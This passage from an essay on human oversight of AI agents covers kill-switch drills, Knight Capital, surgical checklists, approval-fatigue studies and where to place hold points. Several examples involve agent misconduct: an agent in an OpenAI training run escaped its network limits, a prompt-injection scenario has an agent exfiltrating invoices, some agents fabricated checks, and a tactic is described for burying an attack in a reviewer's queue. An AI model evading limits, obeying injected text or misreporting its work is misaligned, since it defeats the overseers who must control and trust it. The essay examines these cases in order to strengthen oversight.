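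Someone has to test an agent's stop mechanism regularly. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run at OpenAI got around the limits on its network access and reached an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The monitoring had worked, and nearly all of the delay came after a person knew about the problem.

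Two days earlier, California's governor had signed an order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Stan notes that experts have doubts about stopping an entire model this way, because large models run in many data centres built so that no single failure can take them down. Stopping a company's own agent is a smaller problem. To test its switch, the company can start a merge on a test copy, with subagents running and emails queued to dummy addresses, then press the switch at a random moment and time how long changes continue. At least one drill should use a task long enough to trigger compaction.

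### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Without a prepared way to stop a system, people improvise, and an improvised stop can add to the damage. This happened in 2012 at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that lost more than $460 million. The system was ordinary trading software rather than an AI agent, but it acted faster than the firm could understand what it was doing. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

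In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. If anything started the function, it would no longer stop when an order was complete.

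On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, since Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders for shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

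Senior staff saw a huge position building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

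Removing the latest change is a common and often sensible response to a sudden fault, but it failed here because the fault was in the old code. Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, and the technicians could then have looked for the fault without losing more money every minute. But the system usually handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so an engineer might well have hesitated to disconnect it on a guess. According to the SEC, Knight needed to give its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An SEC official said when announcing the case that brokers should ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions" and what would limit the harm.

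Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on a blog about running web systems, warns that the SEC's order can't serve as a post-mortem. The SEC wrote the order to establish that Knight had broken a rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order lists the safeguards Knight lacked but gives little idea of what the technicians believed when they removed the code.

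Restoring the customer database too early can cause a similar problem. Suppose the sales manager sees wrong merges at midnight and asks an administrator to restore the backup at once. If the agent is still running, it may find the restored duplicates and merge them again before the restore is finished. The written procedure should therefore be to stop the agent and its subagents, pause the mail queue, check that nothing is still changing, and only then restore the backup.

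### When the loss is faster than the person

In all three cases, people noticed the trouble well before they managed to stop it.

| Case | When someone noticed | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | By 6:00 p.m. | After 6:03 p.m., once Yue reached the computer |
| Knight Capital | At the market's opening | About 45 minutes after the faulty trading began |
| OpenAI's training run | About 15 minutes after the agent's first successful query | About two and a half hours after the alert |

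A better switch would have shortened every one of these, but it can't eliminate the delay. The damage done before a stop is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the total time it takes to notice the problem, decide to stop and halt the agent. A person watching closely needs at least several seconds to notice and decide, and often minutes. At Knight's average rate, even an instant halt one minute after the opening would have come after about 90,000 trades.

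Noticing problems in a running agent may also become harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Some losses, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, happen too fast for anyone to react. The only protection against them is a control that acts before the step or makes it reversible, such as a fixed hold, an automated check or a delayed deletion.

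When harm builds up gradually, a company can slow the agent to a speed that suits the person watching. Suppose the mail service sends ten emails a second, and the sales manager spots a wrong account number after a minute and takes another 30 seconds to stop the mailing. By then, 900 of the 1,180 emails have gone. At one email a second, only 90 would have gone, and the whole mailing would still have taken only about 20 minutes. The manager still has to keep watching, because someone who checks every ten minutes could find even the slow mailing half finished. Slowing the agent doesn't help with deleting the backup, which takes a single call, so that step still needs its hold.

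## Do people catch errors at a checkpoint?

A hold on deleting the backup protects the company only if the person who releases the hold would notice a problem. The four views disagree first about how often that happens. Fixed holds and approval prompts work only if people catch a good share of errors, while supporters of automated checks expect people to miss most of them. Researchers have studied the effect of such pauses in hundreds of thousands of surgical operations.

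### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reports the best-known result. It compared 3,733 patients treated before the WHO checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in cities including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. Rates of complications and death both fell sharply. If the checklist caused the whole difference, it prevented complications in about one patient in 25.

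The study can't establish that the checklist reduced complications, because no hospital continued without it for comparison. Other changes over the same period could have contributed, and staff may also take more care when they know that researchers are counting complications.

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, which allowed a much larger test. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and the other starting three months after.

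| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which allows for a modest benefit but not a near-halving. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after the change and three had significantly more.

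Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals, about 60% of the operations were outpatient procedures, and a fifth were on the eye. But Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among riskier groups either. Among emergency patients, for example, the death rate went from 4.51% to 4.12%.

### Did the teams really use it?

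Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, didn't believe them. In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, he argued that the checklist likely failed because it "was not actually used". A British study had found 55% compliance with checks before surgery and 9% with checks after surgery, and a Dutch study had found full compliance in only 39% of operations. Leape also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear.

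The hospitals' own figures can't settle this. A coordinator, often an operating room nurse, usually records whether the team completed the checklist. The province publishes each hospital's score, which gives staff a reason to record the checklist as complete even when it wasn't. The scores also date from the first half of 2013, at least about two years after the operations in the study.

Even if Leape is right, the Ontario result should worry anyone who plans to require staff to use a checkpoint. Hospitals there reported almost perfect compliance, but outcomes barely changed. A company that requires approvals and then counts them could easily get the same result.

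Later reviews haven't resolved the disagreement. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies, two of them randomised trials. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 and rose in one, and no study in a developed country found a significant fall in deaths. Many hospitals introduced teamwork training along with the checklist, so the effect of the checklist can't be separated from that of the training. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of them randomised.

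Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, look more favourable. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three, and in each the checklist was associated with fewer complications and about a quarter fewer deaths. But González Mariño rated confidence in all three as "critically low", because the meta-analyses pooled mostly observational studies and had flaws in how they combined results and how they accounted for disappointing results that may have gone unpublished. One of the three found a strong link between following the checklist's steps and fewer complications. That fits Leape's explanation, although well-run hospitals may simply be better at both following checklists and avoiding complications.

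The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, but nobody knows by how much. A large randomised trial could have measured the effect in 2009, but one would be hard to run now that so many hospitals use the checklist.

### Operations on the wrong side

Complications are an indirect measure of whether people catch errors, because many patients get an infection or a blood clot even when nobody made a mistake that a colleague could have noticed. Wrong-site surgery is a more direct measure, but it is very rare. AHRQ PSNet's *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery* (2008) summarises a study of nearly three million operations that found about one case per 113,000. At that rate, the Ontario operations after the change would have included about one case, so the Ontario study could not have shown whether a checklist prevents wrong-site surgery.

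The same researchers estimated that the Joint Commission's Universal Protocol might have prevented only eight (62%) of the 13 wrong-site cases with available medical records. *Study: Why are wrong-site surgeries still occurring?* (2006) reports a reply from Richard Croteau of the Joint Commission, who reviewed the cases and concluded that the protocol would have prevented all but one "if it had been followed as it was intended". But Croteau also said that 15% to 20% of organisations weren't doing the time-out consistently. The researchers found that hospitals checked the surgical site an average of 12 times, and they recommended simpler procedures that staff would be more likely to follow.

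Wrong surgeries continue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) counts 127 reports, which include 86 operations at the wrong site, 48 of them on the wrong side of the body. Investigators listed 1,520 contributing factors, or about 12 per case. The most common were:

- staff not following policies (12%)
- a missing or incomplete time-out (10%)
- no shared understanding among the team (10%)
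- fixation on one task at the expense of the wider situation (9%)

These are shares of all the factors, so they don't reveal how many of the 127 cases involved a faulty time-out.

The total was 13% higher than in 2023, but the Joint Commission warns against reading a trend into it because reporting is voluntary. The rise could mean that hospitals made more errors or that they reported more of them. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory counted 427 wrong-site reports, including near misses, from June 2004 to December 2006 and saw no reduction after the Universal Protocol took effect. But the state's reporting system began in 2004, the same year as the protocol, so it has no earlier rate for comparison.

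Distraction appears repeatedly in these investigations. *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* (Gloystein, Heiges and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a Joint Commission list of causes that includes distractions and rushing during the time-out, starting before everyone is ready, and going ahead without full participation. Distraction is a plausible cause, but the investigators began with operations that had gone wrong, so they couldn't tell how often a distracted team catches the error anyway or how often an attentive one misses it.

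### One dangerous command in each session

Researchers can measure the detection rate directly by planting an error and seeing who notices. This is much easier with software than with patients. Anthropic ran such a test before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and approved or refused Claude's actions when prompted. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

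Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this test, having a person review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the number stopped only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were even harder for people to catch.

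Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue doesn't explain the whole result, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. A company that cut its prompts to a handful and changed nothing else might still catch only one in six. Supporters of fixed holds therefore also need their other claim, that people judge better when someone has prepared the request well.

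The experiment probably somewhat understates how well people catch errors. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and a developer whose customers depend on a database may read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it doesn't say how it chose the commands or whether it planted them at random moments. If the moments weren't random, part of the fall could come from hasty testers reaching their fiftieth prompt sooner. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. An independent group should repeat the study, though these weaknesses would have to be very large to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

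### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how much harm Claude had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The threshold for serious harm was roughly deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

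Unlike the paid testers, these users had their own work at stake, but they also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when those actions change live systems, and serious harm is most likely in those sessions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect riskier work.

The choice of sessions could also affect the result. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

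### Why people reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This difference seems to favour fixed holds, since plans come up less often than permission prompts and are easier to read.

However, a rejection rate is weak evidence of how well people catch errors. Suppose ten of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and users refuse 300. The rejection rate is 3% whether they refused all ten dangerous prompts or none of them. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

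Plans have the opposite problem, because people reject them for many reasons besides danger. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who treat this stage as co-planning, steering the agent before it starts. A sales manager might send back the merge plan because it matches customers by phone number instead of by address. That improves the plan, but it doesn't show that the manager would notice a line near the end about deleting old backups.

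Approvals are ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants. It also recommends letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Recording this would make rejection rates much more informative, particularly if users could also mark an action as dangerous.

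The 39% at least shows that many people read plans and are willing to send them back. A checkpoint is useful only if people do this, and they may not do it at action prompts.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Errors in an agent's work are often harder to see than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle these less visible errors by asking 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it was wrong and failed an automatic check, and in two it was wrong but passed. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

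They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt broke down.

| What the participant did | Hidden defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
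| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 28, two of them by another route |

Almost everyone checked something, but many checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent wrote code that added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not reveal the error. Entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

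People did better when they had a recent reason for doubt. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the true difference may be much smaller. Results also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

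Beginner Python programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects, while advanced ones fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company choosing someone to approve the merge should pick a person who knows databases over one who uses agents a lot.

The study weakens the case for live supervision, because participants missed most of the hidden defects even with all the code in front of them and no queue of prompts. However, the tasks were short exercises with little at stake, and one participant gave this as a reason for not checking more.

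### Showing what an action will do

An approver can't catch an error that the request doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better people do with more information. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request itself is suspicious.

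They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them forbidden, in one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
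| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The fourth display stated the consequence in plain words, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Arranging them better may also have helped, but the data are consistent with no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 forbidden requests with the third display and the same number with the fourth.

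With the short description, volunteers refused 45% of the forbidden requests, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The two studies used different people and different dangers, but expectation probably explains part of the gap, because someone who sees a bad request every other time stays suspicious. Most approvers at real companies will see very few bad requests, so the 24% in the last row is probably optimistic for them.

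### What separates a check from a ritual

A useful check is one that the work could fail. An approver who is asked "Does the merge look right?" can skim a few records and agree. Comparing the total value of orders before and after the merge can reveal an error, and so can the test with the refund. One of Dissanayake's participants noticed that the supplied example didn't test a requirement about capital letters, tested that requirement and found the defect.

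The approver also needs to see any evidence against going ahead, which is often already in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the run contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The mistakes typically started about a fifth of the way through the run, so an approver at hold A who sees only the finished merge script doesn't see the part where they usually begin. The request should put failed tests, error messages and mismatched totals at the top, even when the agent reports that it has dealt with them.

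Surgical teams can skip the time-out before an operation, so some hospitals have tried to make that impossible. Gloystein and colleagues describe StartBox, a system in which the surgeon doesn't get the blade for the first incision until the team has completed and recorded the time-out. Staff who find a discrepancy can register a "No Go", which someone must resolve before surgery begins. In 487 operations, staff registered 17. In one, the surgeon had planned to replace a patient's right knee, but the schedule and the signed consent form both specified the left. The team cancelled the operation and later confirmed that the right knee was the one to replace.

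No wrong-site surgery occurred in those 487 operations, but fewer than one would be expected even at the highest published rates. Three of the five authors also have a financial stake in the company. More usefully, staff found 12 of the 17 discrepancies before the patient reached the operating room, by comparing one record with another. For the customer database, this supports comparing the mailing list with the merge results while the agent is still preparing the emails, rather than leaving every comparison to the approver at hold B. The commit adapter in *Guarded Commits* serves the same purpose as the withheld blade, but it can't ensure that the person who approved actually looked.

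Requiring a longer pause would probably not help much. Zagarese and colleagues found that cardiac teams who considered the time-out useful spent longer on it, and their nurses left the room less often during surgery to fetch missing instruments. But the length of the time-out had no clear link with those trips after adjustment for differences between surgeons and hospitals. Staff rated the time-out after the operation, so a smooth operation may have made it seem more useful.

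A company also has to find out whether its checkpoint works, which it can't learn from a log full of approvals like the one Ontario's hospitals had. Approvers need to know whether they catch errors too, because someone who has released 200 sound merges has had no chance to discover that they would miss a bad one. Participants in the coding study improved between rounds, which suggests but doesn't prove that people check better once they have seen what they missed.

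### The missing experiment

No published experiment on agents has tested the kind of hold that supporters of fixed holds recommend. At such a hold, an experienced approver might get one well-prepared request a week, have twenty minutes to judge it, and see a serious error once a year. Anthropic planted errors in a stream of routine prompts, while Hossain and colleagues used well-prepared requests, half of which were bad.

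The experiment would be fairly easy to design. Database administrators could review merges on copies of a database, with the evidence listed for hold A. The researchers would plant a fault in one of every 20 merges, such as a father and son combined into one customer. A second group would review the same merges through ordinary approval prompts. The researchers would also need to count how often each group refused a sound merge, since a reviewer could catch every fault by refusing every merge.

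If good preparation raised the detection rate from 14% to 50%, about 25 planted faults in each group would probably be enough to show it. That means 500 reviews per group, or nearly 170 hours of work at twenty minutes per review. Distinguishing a 50% rate from a 70% rate would take about 90 faults per group.

The main expense is making the faults as rare as they are in practice. With one fault in 1,000 merges, 25 faults would require 25,000 reviews. But the test still needs to include rarity, because a single sound task may have been enough to make the coding participants less watchful. A cheaper version could plant faults in one in five merges for some administrators, one in 20 for others and one in 100 for the rest, then measure how steeply detection falls as faults become rarer.

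## How many hold points, and where

If approvers become less attentive as they get more prompts, each hold a company adds can weaken the others. The company therefore has to focus its approvers' attention where it prevents the most harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating it before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, at points of high uncertainty, and where an action affects people other than the user who set the task. This advice helps a company choose its first few holds but doesn't limit how many to add. The company can set a limit by comparing the burden of each hold with the harm it prevents.

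### When a hold is worth the pause

A hold pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*) > *c*

where:

- *p* is the chance that the step contains a serious error nobody has detected yet
- *d* is the detection rate
- *L* is the loss if the step goes ahead with the error
- *r* is the cost of repair if the approver catches the error
- *c* is the cost of the pause, including the approver's time

Without the hold, the company expects to lose *p* × *L* each time the step runs. With the hold, it pays *c* every time, but in a share *p* × *d* of runs the approver catches an error and the company pays for a repair instead of taking the full loss.

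Suppose one run in 100 reaches the step with a serious error, the approver catches 17% of these errors, repairing a caught error costs $1,000 and the pause costs $50. The money figures are invented, but 17% is roughly how often Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command early in a session. If the step deletes the last good backup and a mistake would cost $500,000, the hold prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.17 × $499,000, or about $848. If the step changes a product description and a mistake would cost $2,000, the same hold prevents an expected loss of only $1.70, which is less than the $50 cost of the pause.

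With the other figures unchanged, the detection rate determines how large the possible loss must be before a $50 pause pays.

| Detection rate | Smallest loss that justifies the pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | $101,000 |
| 17% | About $30,400 |
| 50% | $11,000 |

A company that prepares its requests well can therefore justify more holds than one that shows its approvers a line of code.

Now suppose the company puts fifty minor prompts, each guarding against a $2,000 mistake, ahead of the backup hold. If the approver's detection rate falls to 5%, as it did for Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts, the backup hold prevents about $250 instead of $848, a loss of about $599. The fifty minor prompts together prevent at most $85, so the company would be worse off even if answering them took no time.

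Earlier checks can also reduce the value of a hold. If an automated check stops 89% of the errors first, as Anthropic's did in its experiment, *p* falls from 1% to 0.11%. If the approver then catches only 5% of the rest, as the testers did, the hold before the $500,000 step prevents less than $30 in expected losses and no longer justifies a $50 pause. But *p* stays at 1% for errors that the automated check doesn't look for, such as customers that the merge has wrongly combined.

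The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Refusing sound work costs nothing. If the approver wrongly stops 5% of sound runs and each false alarm costs $400, the hold costs about $20 more per run.
- Serious errors are as easy to spot as minor ones.
- The approver's refusal leads to a complete repair.
- The company cares only about its average loss. A company that a single $500,000 loss would bankrupt should hold more often than the averages suggest.

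The company also has to estimate *p* and *L*, and most companies have little data on either. Rough estimates are often enough, because the two examples differ by a factor of about 500.

### Why reviewing everything can be less safe

A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) goes further than the fifty-prompt example by searching for the best share of actions to send to a person. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, of which Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many are deliberately hard to judge. Some look alarming but delete only files that anyone can download again, while others hide a destructive command in encoded text.

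A guard that combines fixed rules with a Claude model scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to review.

The reviewer is a formula that catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, its detection rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, this happens at about the 65th review, so if all 125 actions go to review, nearly half are reviewed at the 20% detection rate.

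| Capacity of the simulated reviewer | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard sends too few actions to review, dangerous ones run unreviewed, but if it sends too many, low-risk actions fill the queue and the dangerous ones reach a tired reviewer. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time once the attacker had added 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% of routine actions stopped every attack until the attacker had added about 100.

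No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. It also depends on the guard's ability to rank actions by risk. If the guard picked actions at random, more review would always catch more dangerous actions, because even the exhausted reviewer catches one in five. A real reviewer is unlikely to start out catching 100% of dangerous actions, given how much Anthropic's testers missed when they were fresh.

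The best shares in the table aren't targets either, because about two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, while an agent doing office work might propose one dangerous action in several hundred. The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, that a company should remove low-risk requests from an approver's queue before adding new ones.

Some evidence suggests that real reviewers become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) divides reviews of code written by AI agents into ten levels by the reviewer's experience. The approval rate was 27.9% at the lowest level and 42.4% at the highest, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half the reviewers became more likely to approve code, and 28% became less likely. But reviewers also took longer over their reviews, which doesn't fit with hasty approval. A growing backlog could explain the delay, and reviewers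 may also have learned which agents write good code. We can't tell whether the leniency was a mistake without knowing how much of the approved code was faulty.

In Turan's results, what counted as risky also depended on the reviewer. Three AI models playing different kinds of reviewer labelled the same 125 actions, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe while the cautious one called 45 safe. People might agree with each other more or less than these models did. Either way, a company should settle its list of holds before a run, as launch teams settle their commit criteria, so that the list doesn't depend on who is on duty.

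When several requests are waiting, their order matters too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves that no method of giving each request a fixed priority score always produces the best order. In its counterexample, delaying task A does the most harm, but the agent has a 75% chance of settling A through its own search. The person should answer A first if only A and B are waiting, but B first if a third task joins the queue, because the agent will probably settle A by itself and shorten the wait for the others.

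### Spacing reviews over a long task

A company that can do only a few reviews also has to decide how to spread them. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) treats this as a mathematical problem. An agent produces work such as a report in *T* stages, and a person can review it only *K* times. The person knows what the finished work should look like, but the agent has only a short description. At each review, the person reads and comments on everything so far, and the agent revises all of it before continuing.

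The best schedule minimises the sum of two costs. One is the error in the finished work, measured as the squared difference between each stage and what the person wanted. The other is the effort of reviewing. Luo and Ding make three main assumptions:

- The agent's error grows with the number of stages since the last review, and it grows the same way wherever that review fell.
- A review removes a fixed fraction of the error from the stages since the previous review.
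- Later reviews cost more, because the person has more to read.

Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews in the best schedule never get shorter. Suppose a schedule has a gap of five stages followed by a gap of three, so the reviews come after stages 5 and 8. Swapping the gaps moves the reviews to stages 3 and 8. The total error stays the same, because the work still contains one stretch of five stages and one of three. But the earlier review now covers three stages instead of five, so it takes less effort. The same swap improves any schedule with a longer gap before a shorter one.

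If reviewing takes no effort, the best gaps between reviews are equal or differ by one stage. If the effort rises steeply enough with the length of the gap, the person should use all *K* reviews in the first *K* stages and then let the agent continue without review.

Luo and Ding give a formula for a simple case in which the agent's expected error grows by the same amount at every stage. Suppose a review leaves 20% of the error, and the effort of reading one stage counts 0.4 times as much as the error the agent adds in a stage. With ten stages and three reviews, the best schedule is to review after stages 1, 4 and 9. The table shows the formula's results for the schedules that Luo and Ding tested, along with the quality scores from their two experiments.

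| Reviews after stages | Total cost by the formula | Score for related-work sections | Score for web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 31.0 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 16.0 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 11.0 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 12.0 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 16.6 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

In one experiment, an agent wrote the section on earlier research for each of 40 scientific papers. In the other, it built ten web pages. AI models played the human reviewer, who could compare the agent's work with the real section or a detailed design document. AI models also gave the scores, out of ten.

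Any review helped a great deal. For the related-work sections, timing barely affected quality, and all five schedules scored within 0.2 points of one another. Reviewing late mainly meant more reading, about 1,800 tokens (pieces of words) per paper compared with 1,100 for reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. Timing mattered more for the web pages, where the schedules that bunched all three reviews at the beginning or the end did worst.

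However, these experiments hardly test the theorem. Only the schedule with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 violates it, because its gaps are seven, one and one. Even the schedule that Luo and Ding call uniform has gaps of two, three and three, which the theorem allows. On the web pages, this schedule scored higher than the one with reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, whose gaps grow faster.

A more serious limit for hold points is the model's assumption that the agent can always revise its earlier work. That is true of a draft, where a writer can change paragraph two after a review of paragraph six, but not of an email the agent has already sent. The theorem is therefore useful for reviews that steer the work, such as reading the merge plan or checking the first few merged records. A company should first place holds before irreversible steps, wherever those steps fall, and then use the theorem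 to space its remaining reviews.

The assumption that review time grows with the number of steps also fails for some holds. At hold B, the approver compares totals and reads five sample emails, which takes about as long after 40 steps as after 400. If every review takes the same time, the model gives nearly even spacing between holds.

### Where errors enter a run

An early review helps only if there is already an error to find. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Of the errors that led to the failures, 13 occurred when agents received the task, 24 during planning and 34 while carrying out actions. Most of the rest occurred when agents interpreted or checked results. In 42% of runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never performed.

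Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied a larger set of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. An AI model drafted the labels and two people checked each one. The labels marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the earliest visible sign of trouble. The median run had 27 steps.

| Event | Median step |
|---|---|
| The decisive error | 7 |
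| The agent can no longer recover on its own | About 12 |
| The earliest visible sign | About 16 |

In one run, an agent building a website tried to switch to the project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the site in the wrong folder, and nothing looked wrong until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project's history.

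A person could still have moved those files. Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable when the agent didn't recover, which is different from reaching a point of no return. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are more than a year old, and their agents passed only 19% to 45% of the tasks. Newer agents make fewer of these errors, though the study can't show whether their remaining errors come at the same stage.

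The most common cause, behind 31% of the failures, was an assumption the agent never checked. Software can catch these errors without taking any of an approver's attention, by confirming which folder the agent is in, or which database it has connected to, before any consequential step.

Wang and colleagues also recorded which kinds of control could have seen and reached each error.

| Control | Share of the 95 failed runs |
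|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A written statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the real system before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops stalled runs | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

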